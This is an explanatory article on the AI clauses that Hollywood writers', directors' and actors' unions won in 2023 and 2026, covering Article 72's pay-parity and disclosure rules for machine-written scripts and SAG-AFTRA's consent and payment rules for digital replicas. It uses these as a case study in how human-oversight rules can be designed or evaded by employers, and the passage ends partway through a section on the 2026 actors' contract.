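# AI clauses in creative labor contracts as a model for human oversight of automated systems

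## How a union contract can govern an employer's use of AI

AI clauses in labor contracts are terms that a union negotiates with an employer to limit how the employer uses artificial intelligence. In the United States, the best-known examples come from film and television, where the unions of writers, directors and actors won them in 2023 and extended them in 2026. Most concern generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video from patterns learned from data. Some require a company to disclose that it has used AI, or to get a worker's permission before using it. Others keep a person in control of what the system produces.

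Observers disagreed about how much such terms achieve. When the writers settled, *Hollywood screenwriters' deal hints at future labor battles* (Coyle, 2023) reported that Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology, hoped the deal would become a model for other industries because it more or less ensured that humans would work alongside AI. The media executive Barry Diller thought the writers had spent months on a paragraph that protected nobody. Interest has since spread beyond Hollywood. *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that lax federal oversight of AI at work was pushing unions to seek safeguards in their contracts instead.

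### How a collective agreement becomes binding

A collective agreement is a binding contract between a union and one or more employers that sets pay and working rules for everyone in the covered jobs, including workers who voted against it. Most American workers have no such contract. In Hollywood, the major studios and streaming services bargain as a group through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents more than 350 producers, according to Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024). A company that signs the agreement is called a signatory.

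Negotiators settle the text, but the union's members have the last word. In 2023 the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, reached a tentative deal with the AMPTP on November 8. Its board approved the deal two days later, and members ratified it on December 5 by 78.33% to 21.67%. SAG-AFTRA (2023) had warned them that the contract would not be valid until a majority of those voting said yes, and that after a "no" the studios might withdraw some of what they had offered. Employers get no such second look. The NLRB, in *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, includes refusing to sign an agreement already reached in its long list of things an employer may not do. (The NLRB is the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that polices bargaining in the private sector.)

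The agreement then runs for a fixed term. The 2023 contract of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) lasted until May 1, 2026, and its replacement lasts until May 1, 2030 (WGA, 2026). During the term, an employer may not change any provision without the union's consent, and it may refuse to discuss changes that the union wants. Because AI changes so fast, four years is a long time for both sides to be bound by the same wording.

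### What an employer must bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 obliges employers and unions to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". In 1958 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the duty covers only those subjects and does not require either party to yield on them. Either side may decline to bargain over anything else. If good-faith talks reach a real deadlock, the employer may declare an impasse and put its last offer into effect, though the union can contest whether the deadlock was real, as the NLRB explains in *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*.

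It is unsettled whether the duty to bargain covers a decision to bring in AI, and two Supreme Court cases point to different answers. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a company replaced its own maintenance workers with a contractor's to save on labor costs, and the Court held that it should have bargained first. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a company shut part of its business, and the Court held that it could do so without bargaining over the decision. A studio that replaces a writer with a language model to save the fee resembles the first company, while one that uses the model to make a new kind of product is closer to the second. Many decisions will have both motives, and the NLRB has not yet said how it would treat them. Brookings takes a firmer position, describing technology as a management prerogative over which the studios could lawfully refuse to bargain in 2023.

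Employers' lawyers give more cautious advice. Marvin Kaplan, a former chair of the NLRB, said in Jackson Lewis' *When AI Sets the Bargaining Table* (2026), a law firm's podcast, that an employer whose use of AI affects working conditions must bargain before it starts using the system. The duty extends to what the employer does with the output. If software times a driver's delivery stops, the parties must bargain over both the timing and whether a long stop can lead to discipline. Even where an employer may make the decision alone, it must still bargain over the effects on workers, such as severance pay, though by then the union has little leverage.

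A union can also sign away its right to bargain. Most contracts contain a management-rights clause, which lists things the employer may do on its own, and disputes are usually over how specific that list must be. Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Returns to Clear and Unmistakable Waiver Test* (2024) describes a trash-hauling company that put video cameras in its 400 trucks, cited a clause that let it "implement changes in equipment", and lost. The NLRB announced in *Board Returns to 'Clear and Unmistakable Waiver' Standard* that an employer must bargain over such changes unless the union has expressly given up its right to bargain over them.

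That rule may not last. A new Republican majority took shape on the Board in August 2026, and Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* (2026), another law firm's analysis, predicts a return to a looser test, under which the contract's ordinary language need only cover what the employer did. A few old words about equipment could then allow an employer to use a great deal of AI. Kaplan said that most contracts he had seen still had no AI language, so for many unions the old equipment wording is the only contract language that applies to AI.

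The same statute gives unions a right to information. With certain exceptions, an employer must provide, without unreasonable delay, any information the union requests that is relevant and reasonably necessary to representing its members. A union that learns of a new scheduling tool can ask what data the tool takes in and how managers use the results. But the union has to know there is something to ask about. Workers may not notice when an AI system drafts a document or ranks job applicants, which is one reason unions bargain for disclosure even though the law already entitles them to information they request.

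### Arbitration and the promise not to strike

When a union believes that an employer has broken the agreement, it files a grievance. If the two sides cannot settle it, they go to grievance arbitration, a private procedure in which a neutral arbitrator decides whether a breach occurred and, if so, orders a remedy. The arbitrator interprets the contract and cannot add rules that the parties left out. The right to arbitrate also comes from the contract. In 2023, SAG-AFTRA told its members that because its previous agreements had terminated, it could not arbitrate claims that arose afterward without the producers' consent.

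Unions usually agree not to strike while the contract runs in return for arbitration. The Animation Guild's *No Strike, No Lockout* (2017) reproduces a typical clause, in which the union promises not to strike, picket or boycott "for any reason whatsoever". The only exception is when a producer fails to comply with an arbitration award. The Guild points to similar clauses in the writers', directors', actors' and crew agreements.

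These rules leave a union with few options in the middle of a contract. If a studio introduces an AI tool in the second year, the union can request information and, where the law requires it, demand bargaining. It can also file a grievance if a clause covers the tool. If no clause does, and the law leaves the decision to management, members must keep working alongside the tool until the contract expires. The union's power over the tool therefore depends largely on what negotiators wrote into the contract before anyone knew what the tool would be.

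### The disputes of 2023

AI was not among the WGA's priorities when the union began preparing for talks at the end of 2022. ChatGPT had just appeared, and within a few months members were raising it at every meeting. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) quotes Mike Schur, a member of the bargaining committee, who feared that the companies might decide before the next talks in 2026 that they did not need writers. Even if studios still needed writers, they could have a machine produce the first draft and hire a writer only to revise it. The minimum fee for rewriting a screenplay was just over a quarter of the fee for an original one.

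The union proposed that AI could not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material, and that companies could not train AI on scripts the contract covered. The studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology, according to the WGA's (2023) table of the two sides' positions on May 1, 2023, the day before the strike began.

The directors' and actors' unions were bargaining in the same season. The directors settled in June without a strike. The actors walked out on July 14, worried most about the copying of their voices and bodies, and writers and actors were on strike together for the first time since 1960. The studios made the writers a fuller offer on August 11. 404 Media's *Disney and Netflix Concede AI Is Not a Person or a Writer* called the offer's central point on AI a small concession, which it was, because the AMPTP had already argued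 in May that only a person could count as a writer under the existing contract. Four studio chief executives joined the talks on September 20, and the writers' strike ended on September 26, after 148 days. The actors suspended their strike on November 9.

In public, AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023) attributed the studios' reluctance to unresolved legal questions. It said that writers themselves wanted to use AI without losing credit, but that nobody could copyright what the AI produced, so the subject needed "a lot more discussion". In private, the studios said they did not want to limit themselves on something that might be useful later, according to the WGA negotiator Greg Iwinski, whose account appears in /Film's *Why The WGA Won't Budge On The Issue Of Robots Writing Screenplays*. Iwinski was not a neutral witness, but the motive is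 plausible. A company that accepts a limit on a tool it does not yet use cannot estimate what it is giving up or remove the limit until the contract ends, whereas it loses nothing by waiting.

Waiting weakens a union's position because it can strike only when the contract expires, and its bargaining power is greatest while the employer still needs its members. Writers also remembered striking for 100 days in 2007 over what became streaming. They won modest terms, and streaming then took over the industry. Julie Plec, a showrunner on the same panel as Iwinski, sympathized with executives who saw no sense in setting rules for something they did not understand, but she still wanted the rules in writing.

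Refusing to discuss AI probably hurt the studios more than talking would have. Brookings found that the refusal persuaded writers the threat was close, and several executives later conceded that it may have been a mistake. The studios may have been right that there was little to regulate yet. In 2025 the WGA's magazine, Written By, reported that the union had met with every major studio and had seen no evidence of AI writing scripts. The clauses may have deterred the practice, but it is equally possible that the tools were not good enough for anyone to want to use them.

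### Four kinds of clause

The contracts that came out of these disputes, and the ones that followed, use four kinds of AI clause.

- A disclosure clause obliges the employer to tell a worker or the union about its use of AI. Under the writers' 2023 terms, as the Authors Guild summarizes them in *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*, a company that gives a writer AI-generated material must say so.
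- A consent clause forbids a use of AI unless the affected worker agrees to it. The actors' 2023 contract requires a performer's informed consent before a studio makes a digital replica, a computer-made version of that performer's voice or likeness.
- A notice-and-bargain clause obliges the employer to tell the union before it uses AI in a given way, and to negotiate. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) describes one in the new actors' contract, which applies when a producer wants an AI-generated character in a role that a human would otherwise play.
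- A human oversight clause requires a person to review, direct or keep authority over what an AI system produces or decides. The directors' 2026 contract reinforces the director's creative authority over AI-generated footage.

The four types of clause differ mainly in who can stop the employer. Disclosure clauses do not let anyone stop it, but they tell people when to use any other rights they have. Consent clauses give a veto to the individual worker, who may feel pressure to agree because they badly want the job. Notice and bargaining clauses involve the union, which is harder to pressure, but they require the employer only to negotiate and do not give the union a veto. Human oversight clauses usually allow the employer to use the system and are meant to control what happens afterward. They are the closest of the four to what AI policy generally means by keeping a human in the loop, and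 also the easiest to satisfy on paper.

### Five questions to ask of an oversight rule

Five questions reveal most of the weaknesses in this kind of rule, whether it is in a contract, a statute or a company policy.

1. What triggers it? A duty that begins when AI "makes a decision" may never begin at all if the employer describes every output as a recommendation.
2. Who decides? The overseer needs the power to say no, and some protection against a manager who dislikes hearing it.
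3. What does the overseer get to see? Someone who sees only the system's conclusion can check its spelling and not much else.
4. What standard applies? "Appropriate review" gives an arbitrator almost nothing to measure conduct against.
5. What does a breach cost? If skipping the review saves $200,000 a year and the only penalty is an order to start reviewing, a company loses little by waiting until someone catches it.

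A rule can do well on four of these and still fail. Take an invented clause for a studio that uses AI to screen unsolicited scripts:

> The Company shall not reject a script on the recommendation of an AI system unless a story editor with full authority to overrule the recommendation has reviewed it and concluded that the script falls below the standard the Company applies to scripts that people read. For each breach, the Company shall pay the writer $5,000 and have a story editor read the script.

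This clause covers any rejection made on the system's advice, gives a named kind of employee the final say, uses a standard the company already applies, and makes a breach costly. But it requires the editor to review only the recommendation, which in practice might be a score out of 100 and a one-paragraph summary written by the same system. If the system has misread the third act, the summary will misdescribe it, and an editor working through 300 recommendations a week will conclude in good faith that the script is weak. If the union files a grievance, the company can produce a log showing that the editor opened every recommendation, and the arbitrator will probably find that the company kept its promise.

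Replacing "reviewed the recommendation" with "read the script" would fix the clause. The studio would then have to pay someone to read every script it turns down, which would eliminate most of the savings it hoped to get by buying the system.

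## Writers: disclosure and pay rules for machine-written scripts

The Writers Guild's contract also works mainly by removing the savings from using AI. A studio may use AI to draft a screenplay, but when it hires a writer to rework the draft, it must pay as though the draft did not exist. The rule is in Article 72, which the Guild and the studios added to their basic agreement in the deal that ended the 2023 strike (WGA, 2023). With one addition, the article stays in force until May 2030.

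### Who counts as a writer

Paragraph A distinguishes generative AI, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, from "traditional AI", such as visual-effects software and operational or analytical programs. Most of the article covers only generative AI. A program that predicts how much a script would earn is probably analytical, so a studio could use one without triggering paragraphs C to G. But a single chatbot can both evaluate a script and rewrite it, and the parties included no test for deciding which kind of AI it is at a given moment.

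In paragraph B, the companies agreed that because neither kind of AI is a person, neither can be a "writer", and nothing either produces is "literary material". *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* explains that "literary material" is a term of art for the writing the Guild covers. Pay, credit and any rights a writer keeps depend on it. The wording also applies to earlier contracts, so no company can argue that a script it generated with AI in 2022 counts as literary material.

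Paragraph B would do little for writers by itself. It could even help a studio, since nobody earns a fee for text that is not literary material. It also does not stop a studio from filming an AI-written script with no writer involved, though the studio would struggle to claim copyright in the script.

### When the company supplies the draft

Paragraph C, the main provision, applies when a company gives a writer text produced by generative AI and tells the writer to base a script on it. The company must disclose where the text came from, and it may not treat the text as another writer's draft when it works out pay, credit or separated rights.

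A writer who revises an existing script, which the contract calls assigned material, earns less than one who writes a script from scratch. AI text does not count as assigned material, so being given it to revise cannot lower the writer's fee.

Credit depends on whether the script adapts source material, an existing work such as a novel, which weakens the screenwriter's claim to have originated the story. One writer told the Los Angeles news site LAist that nobody should treat AI output like a book up for adaptation, because it does not stand on its own. Credited writers also receive residuals, the payments due when a film or program is shown again or moves to another outlet. For a theatrical film, writers share 1.2% of what the distributor takes in from television and streaming, or $240,000 on receipts of $20 million.

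Hollywood writers normally give up the copyright in their scripts, but a writer who originates a story can keep "separated rights" in it. These include the right to publish the story as a book or put it on stage, and payments if the company makes a sequel. Companies sometimes contest claims to these rights. Under the memorandum the WGA (2026) signed this year, a company has 30 days to dispute certain claims over films, up from 20, and must attach a copy of the assigned material to support its case. Without paragraph C, a studio could attach a machine-written draft and argue that the story existed before the writer joined the project.

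An exception covers text that someone has already published or exploited. If a studio published an AI-written novel and then hired a writer to adapt it, the ordinary rules for adaptations would apply. The companies promised not to publish AI text "for the purposes of evading this provision", but the Guild would have to prove why a company published something. A studio that bought the film rights to somebody else's AI-written bestseller would not break that promise.

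### The contract's first example in dollars

In the first of two worked examples that the parties attached to paragraph C, a company gives Writer A an AI-produced screenplay and nothing else, and asks for a rewrite. The company must pay at least the minimum for a screenplay, plus an additional amount due when a writer has no assigned material. For a film that costs $5 million or more, AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026) list these amounts as $103,822 and $23,077 until May 1, 2027. The total is $126,899, which the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) lists as the minimum for an original screenplay without a treatment (a prose version of the story).

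| Minimum fee for reworking an AI-written screenplay | Film costing $5 million or more | Film costing less than $5 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under Article 72 | $126,899 | $61,990 |
| At the ordinary rewrite rate | $46,152 | $30,273 |
| Saving that Article 72 removes | $80,747 | $31,717 |

Employers also pay 27.75% of the fee into the writers' pension, health and parental leave funds. With those contributions, the saving on the more expensive film would have been about $103,000.

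Since May 2026 there has also been a middle rate of $57,500 for a "page-one rewrite", in which the writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing script. Many writers would have to do that with a machine's draft. But the rate applies only if the writer's contract contains the words "page-one rewrite", so a company that wanted to pay less could leave them out. Without Article 72, the ordinary rewrite rate is therefore the more realistic comparison.

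In the second half of the example, the company hires Writer B to revise Writer A's script. Writer B gets the ordinary $46,152, because Writer A is a person and that script is assigned material. The company has spent $173,051, the same amount it would have spent if Writer A had started from a blank page. This is a pay-parity rule, a contract term that makes using AI cost the employer as much as using a person.

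The company might owe even more. The 2026 agreement guarantees a paid rewrite to any writer hired for a first draft at up to 225% of the minimum, up from 200%. Example 1 does not mention this guarantee, but the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page of advice for members, tells a writer in A's position that "you would be treated as the first writer". If an arbitrator agreed, Writer A could also claim the paid rewrite.

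Example 2 applies the same method to television. The company supplies an AI-written story and asks for a teleplay (a television script). For an hour-long program at network prime-time rates, it must pay $47,460 for story and teleplay together, rather than $31,225 for the teleplay alone.

### Why the pay rule can work when disclosure fails

The pay rule applies whether or not the company discloses that a text is AI-generated. AI text does not count as assigned material, so a writer who finds out later can still claim the difference in pay, subject to the contract's deadlines.

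The rule also changes a studio's incentives. A studio that intends to comply saves nothing on fees by using an AI draft, so the Guild has little reason to watch it. To justify a rewrite fee, a studio that intends to cheat has to give the writer a script to rewrite, and scripts normally have a paid author. If the film gets made, the company must send its proposed writing credits to the Guild and to every participating writer. Someone may then ask who wrote the first draft, and the company would have to invent an author or admit that no person wrote it.

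Many scripts never reach that point, though, and a studio that gets caught owes little extra. Article 72 sets no penalty of its own, and the general rule on late payment adds interest of 1.5% a month, or about $1,200 on $80,747. A studio that underpaid a writer and lost an arbitration a year later might owe around $95,000, instead of the roughly $81,000 it should have paid at the start. A company that thought it had even a fair chance of going unnoticed would come out ahead on average by underpaying. The rule is much better at removing the temptation for ordinary studios than at punishing a determined cheat, and a penalty set at a multiple of the unpaid fee would have been a stronger deterrent.

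Article 72 also equalizes only the minimums. A writer who could get $300,000 for an original screenplay might be offered $126,899 to rework a machine-written draft. The article would allow that offer, and the writer's agent would have to negotiate for more.

The larger gap is in television, where many writers earn a weekly wage. The minimum for a writer-producer on a series is $9,223 a week for a job of 20 weeks or more, and $10,254 for a job of 10 to 19 weeks. If AI outlines let a studio finish in 10 weeks what used to take 20, it would save $81,920 per writer, about as much as it would have saved on the film script. The pay rule would not apply because each writer would still receive the correct weekly rate. This is close to what Written By calls a speed-up, with more work falling on fewer writers.

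Article 72 does not solve that problem, but another part of the Guild's contract partly does. On many streaming and pay-television series, the company must employ two writers besides the showrunner during production, each for 20 weeks or the length of production, whichever is shorter. The rule will cover more of these series from January 2027. It does not mention AI, but the company must employ the writers for those weeks whatever software it buys.

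### What the disclosure clause misses

The duty to disclose covers less than the Guild's advice to members suggests. Under the contract, a company must disclose when it gives a writer AI-produced material and tells the writer to base a script on it. The WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, extends the duty to AI-generated notes, the comments that executives send back on a draft. The Guild's advice page also extends it to material that merely incorporates AI text. The Guild may be right about what the negotiators meant, but an arbitrator reading the contract literally would have trouble finding either duty in it. The omission of notes matters because an executive who has a chatbot critique every draft can greatly influence a script without supplying any of it.

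The clause does not cover some other uses of AI. A studio that has AI recommend which scripts to buy has nothing to disclose, because it gives no AI text to a writer. The clause also does not cover text that passes from writers to companies. Some companies ask to run AI transcription during pitch meetings. The Guild advises members to refuse, because a transcript amounts to written material that the writer has left behind for free, but Article 72 contains no rule on transcription.

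When a company does disclose AI material, it tells only the writer. The finished film carries no label, and the company does not have to tell the Guild. The Guild asks members to report any AI material they receive to its research department, but a writer who hopes to work for the same studio again may prefer not to.

A company can disclose only the AI use it knows about. If a producer drafts a story with a chatbot and sends it to a studio executive without saying so, the executive may pass it to a writer in good faith, and the writer will not learn that AI was used. Article 72 does not require the company to ask its suppliers whether they used AI or to record their answers. Both requirements would cost little, and without them a company that avoids asking is in a safer position than one that asks.

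The Guild has not publicized any case that tests the clause. Its advice page, as updated on November 13, 2026, lists letters to studios, briefs in copyright suits and responses to government consultations, but no grievance or arbitration award under Article 72. Written By reported in 2025 that the Guild had seen no evidence of AI-written scripts. That is mildly reassuring, but the Guild relies largely on what studios tell it and what members notice, so it would probably miss an AI draft that a studio did not disclose and no member spotted.

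### Writers who use AI themselves

Paragraph D requires writers to get the company's consent before using generative AI and to follow its policies on privacy, ethics and security. The company can refuse any use, including one that might weaken its copyright. If it agrees, the script still counts as the writer's literary material, with full pay and credit. The writer who spoke to LAist described this as staying open to the future, although every writer he knew hated AI.

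Paragraph E bars companies from requiring writers, as a condition of employment, to use a program to generate what would otherwise be literary material. Companies may still require programs that do not generate written material, such as a plagiarism checker.

The protection only covers who operates the program. A studio cannot order a writer to prompt ChatGPT for a first draft, but an executive can write the prompt, hand over the result, and tell the writer to work from it. Paragraph C regulates this situation. The writer gets full pay for the job but has no right under Article 72 to refuse the arrangement.

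### Training, and what writers won in 2026

In 2023, the Guild and the studios could not agree on whether anyone may train AI on Guild members' scripts. Paragraph F records the disagreement and reserves each side's rights. The Guild can still argue that training falls within the rights some television writers retain in their work, a point the studios did not concede.

The studios usually own the copyright, so the Guild had to press them to defend it. In a December 2024 letter quoted by the trade outlet IBC, the Guild accused them of having "done nothing to stop this theft" while technology companies trained models on entire libraries. In October 2026 the Guild joined two briefs supporting *The New York Times* in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

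Paragraph G requires each company to meet with the Guild at least twice a year, if the Guild asks, to discuss how the company uses and intends to use generative AI in development and production. The meetings are subject to "appropriate confidentiality agreements". Depending on their terms, these agreements could prevent the Guild from warning writers about a new tool they will have to work with.

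For the 2026 contract, the writers wanted to be paid when their work was licensed to AI companies. John August, a screenwriter who co-chaired the negotiating committee, set out the case in The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. He accepted that the companies own the copyrights. But writers have always received a share when an employer earns more from their work, and he saw no reason to treat a license to an AI company differently from a rerun. Disney had recently announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, tied to the video generator Sora. August told the news site ArcaMax that the deal made it clear the studios intended to profit from AI. He expected them to say it was too early for rules, and he cited the union's experience with DVDs and the internet as a reason not to believe them.

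The studios did make roughly that argument, and it prevailed. According to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*, people with knowledge of the talks said that the AMPTP did not want to set a payment for licenses when no studio was about to grant one. By then OpenAI had shut Sora down and the Disney partnership had dissolved. The point about timing was reasonable, but it also weakens the studios' case for refusing. Refusing let them avoid a precedent, but if no licenses were coming, a promise to share the proceeds would have cost them very little before 2030.

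The Guild instead got a right to notice under a new part of paragraph G. A company that licenses covered scripts to train AI must tell the Guild in writing and meet to discuss the license if the Guild asks. The discussion can include payment, "if any", to writers. The actors' and directors' unions won similar clauses later in the year.

The duty arises only when several conditions hold at once:

- The license goes to a company outside the studio's own corporate group. Amazon's studio signed the agreement, and a license from it to Amazon's own AI business would not count.
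- The studio receives compensation for it.
- The scripts will train a system that is commercially available to the public. A private tool built for one studio would not count.
- The system's purpose is to create new outputs.

The clause sets no deadline for notice, and it applies when a company "grants" a license, so notice could arrive after the signing. It is also unclear whether the clause covers finished films. The WGA tells members in its summary of the deal that it covers scripts and the productions based on them, but the contract mentions only literary material. A studio could argue that licensing a film does not license the script.

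A duty to discuss payment is also not a duty to bargain over it. The negotiators added a sentence preserving the companies' rights under federal labor law, to match one that already preserved the Guild's. A studio will probably cite the new sentence if the Guild demands payment before the contract expires. The clause is still useful, because the Guild would enter the 2030 talks knowing which companies had sold licenses and perhaps for how much. It lacked that kind of information when the studios told it there was nothing to discuss.

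The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) described the deal as fairly light on AI. The Guild's priorities explain why, since its health plan had lost $122 million from its reserves in two years. The AMPTP's new president, Greg Hessinger, opened by offering a large increase in health contributions, according to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood's Labor Talks*, and the two sides settled in three weeks. The plan will receive at least $321 million over the contract, and in return the studios got a four-year term instead of the usual three. The trade is understandable because most members will notice the health money sooner than anything in Article 72.

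### What the job figures can show

Writers have had less work since the 2023 strike. TheWrap reported that studios had since approved fewer films and series and so employed fewer writers. The Guild's summary of the 2026 deal also says an "industry contraction" reduced the number of jobs, though it gives no count. The contraction left more writers relying on a scheme that extends their health coverage between jobs, which is partly why the health plan ran short of money.

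We can learn almost nothing about the AI clauses from the decline in jobs. ArcaMax describes other causes, with productions moving overseas and the major studios making fewer films and shows. Article 72 sets the pay for reworking a machine's draft, and a studio that cancels a series owes nothing under it. There is also no good comparison group, since the major studios all accepted the same terms at the same time. Without the clauses, jobs might have fallen further or by the same amount.

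The mix of jobs would be more informative than the total. If studios were hiring people only to revise machine drafts, as writers feared, first-draft jobs should shrink relative to rewrites. WGA East's *Screen Compensation Guide* (2025) analyzed nearly 800 deals for higher-budget films under the 2023 contract and found that first drafts made up more than half. One figure cannot show a trend, and a studio that obeyed the pay rule might record an AI rework as a first draft because it has to pay for the work as one. But if that share fell sharply in the next edition, the Guild would have good reason to ask the studios where their first drafts were coming from.

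## Actors: consent to digital replicas

Unlike the writers' contract, the actors' contract gives performers a right to refuse. An actor can withhold permission for a digital replica, although a studio may respond by hiring someone else.

Permission matters because the employer owns the replica. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* explains that a producer owns everything it makes from an actor's work on a film, including a scan. The consent rules are exceptions that the union bargained for. Without them, an actor who objected to a reuse would have to rely on whatever protection state law offered.

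### Two kinds of replica

The memorandum that SAG-AFTRA (2023) signed with the studios defines two kinds of replica. (It has separate rules for synthetic performers, AI-generated characters who resemble no real actor.)

- An employment-based digital replica copies the voice or likeness of someone working on the film or program. The producer makes it with the performer's "physical participation", usually a scan, and uses it to show the performer doing something they did not actually perform.
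- An independently created digital replica looks or sounds like a recognizable performer whom the producer has not hired for the film. It must also play a character. A replica of a dead film star playing herself in a drama about her life falls outside the definition.

An independent replica might come from old footage, or the performer might own it and license it to studios.

### What the producer must ask, and when

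A producer who wants to scan an actor must give notice 48 hours ahead, or at the time of hiring if that is later. The actor must agree to the scan in a "clear and conspicuous" statement and sign or initial it separately from the rest of the contract. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members, explains that large or bold type helps but is not enough without the separate signature. The union also tells members that the producer must get their consent 48 hours ahead. The memorandum sets that deadline only for the notice, so a producer who gave notice on time could collect the signature just before the scan.

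Even after an actor agrees to a scan, the producer needs consent to use the replica in new scenes of the same film, and that consent must be to a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". The employment contract can include this consent, so an actor may agree to both the scan and its use in the film on the day they take the job.

For any other film, or for another medium such as a video game, the producer must get the actor's written consent and negotiate a separate payment. The producer cannot get this consent when hiring the actor, except for projects planned together, such as a trilogy. An actor hired for the first film can then agree to replicas in the other two if the producer describes the use in each, but the consent is valid for a later film only if the actor also works on that film or has died before its production starts.

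The union seems too optimistic in its confidence that an arbitrator would read "reasonably specific" to mean "specific", since negotiators who meant that could have omitted "reasonably". One arbitrator might accept "The replica will appear in battle scenes", while another might want to know whether the character kills anyone.

An independent replica involves no scan, so there is no notice period or scanning fee. Before using the replica, the producer must get the performer's signature on a document with the same kind of description. The producer must also bargain over the price. In 2023 the contract set no minimum price, though the producer owed pension and health contributions on whatever it paid.

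For both kinds of replica, an actor's consent continues after death unless the actor limited it in writing. If the actor died without consenting, the producer must ask whoever controls the actor's rights, usually the estate. If nobody can identify or find that person, the union decides. SAG-AFTRA says it will first make sure the producer has tried every reasonable way of finding them.

### What needs no consent

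The exceptions are long, partly because studios had been altering performances digitally for decades and did not want to ask permission for routine work. The 2023 terms require no consent for:

- New footage or sound that remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded".
- Ordinary post-production, such as changes to makeup, timing, pitch or continuity. The list also includes "an adjustment in dialogue or narration".
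- Dubbing, along with changes needed to sell the film in a particular market. An airline, for example, may want a line about a plane crash replaced.
- Scenes that nobody could perform without serious risk to life or health, or in which the performer is unrecognizable, as under a mask. Studios already used digital technology for these.
- Independent replicas in work that the First Amendment protects, including satire, docudrama and biography.

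The second item could cause the most trouble. Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" is plainly an adjustment in dialogue, but changing "I didn't do it" to "I did it" is arguably one too.

A producer who uses a replica without the required consent faces a claim in arbitration, where remedies "shall be limited to monetary damages". The arbitrator therefore cannot order the producer to remove the replica from the film. When a studio has $150 million invested in a release, the actor's right to refuse may work more like a right to compensation, in an amount the arbitrator sets afterward.

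### Two performers, from scan to reuse

Suppose a studio is making a film about a protest. Ruth is a background actor who marches in the crowd, and Carl is a day performer (an actor hired by the day) who plays a police officer with a few lines. The studio scans both on the day they work. AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) sets Ruth's minimum at $231 a day and Carl's at $1,283 until June 30, 2027.

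Carl initials a clause in his contract, and Ruth initials her voucher, the form that records her day's work. Neither earns extra for the scan, because it counts as part of the working day. If the studio had called them in on another day just to scan them, it would normally have owed each a full day's pay. But Carl would have received only half a day's pay, $641.50, if the session lasted no more than four hours and the studio had scheduled it to suit him.

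During editing, the studio expands Carl's role, using his replica in scenes that would have taken him three more days to film. It owes him $3,849 for those days, plus residuals if the scenes stay in the film. His fees total $5,132, which is $676 more than the $4,456 minimum for hiring him for the week. The studio also pays pension and health contributions on the replica's days. The contribution rate for principal performers has been 22% since September 2026, according to SAGindie's *NOTICE* (2026).

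Ruth's replica joins a crowd outside city hall in a later scene, and she gets no extra pay. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* confirms that a background actor's payment for making a replica also covers its use in the same film. Ruth would be paid more only if the studio gave her replica a principal role. She would earn $2,566 for a principal role that would have taken two days in person.

| What the studio does | Minimum owed to Ruth | Minimum owed to Carl |
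|---|---:|---:|
| Films and scans them on the same day | $231 | $1,283 |
| Uses the replica for three more days' worth of similar work in the same film | $0 | $3,849 |
| Uses the replica in an unplanned sequel, with new consent | $231 | $1,283 plus residuals |

The terms for Carl are close to the writers' pay-parity rule. The studio still saves money on the crew, the set and the catering, but not on Carl's pay. However, the producer estimates how many days the scenes would have taken. It must do this in good faith and use objective criteria, but the memorandum does not require it to show Carl the calculation, and counting two days instead of three would save it $1,283. A film star paid a large flat fee under the contract's Schedule F has no right to extra pay for a replica, and neither does an actor whose fee already covered enough days.

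For the sequel, the contract sets a minimum rate but no method for counting days. A studio could argue that one day's pay is enough, however often the replica appears. The separate consent is worth having mainly because it lets Carl refuse that offer.

Ruth's best protection is a hiring rule that applies whether or not she consents to a replica. The contract sets how many background actors in a scene the producer must hire on union terms, and the producer may not use replicas to avoid hiring them. *The 2026 SAG-AFTRA Contract* (Hochfeld, 2026) gives the number as 85 for films and 26 (up from 25) for television programs. Above that number, the producer can use as many replicas as it wants. The contract also bars the producer from using Ruth's replica to avoid hiring her, but because background actors often work a day at a time, she would struggle to prove that anyone had planned to call her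 back.

Even so, Ruth is better off than she might have been. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the studios had wanted to pay background actors for half a day to be scanned and then use the replicas for any purpose.

### What the 2026 contract repaired

When the two sides negotiated again in 2026, the union had spent more than two years answering members' questions about the 2023 terms. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the changes the union won, which are a good guide to where the 2023 terms had failed or seemed likely to fail.

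**Replicas made without a scan.** The 2023 definitions covered two kinds of replica, employment-based and independently created. An employment-based replica required the performer's physical participation, but producers can now build one from footage they shoot for the film. Neither definition clearly covered such a replica, because the actor had arguably not taken part in making it, and the actor's job on the film ruled out the independent kind. The union was already reading the participation requirement loosely in 2024, when SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* told members only that they "might be asked to participate". Under the new terms, a replica made without a scan still counts as employment-based, with all the same protections. It is less clear how the 48-hour notice would work, since the period is counted back from the time the actor must arrive to be scanned. An actor may first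 hear of the replica when the producer asks to use it.

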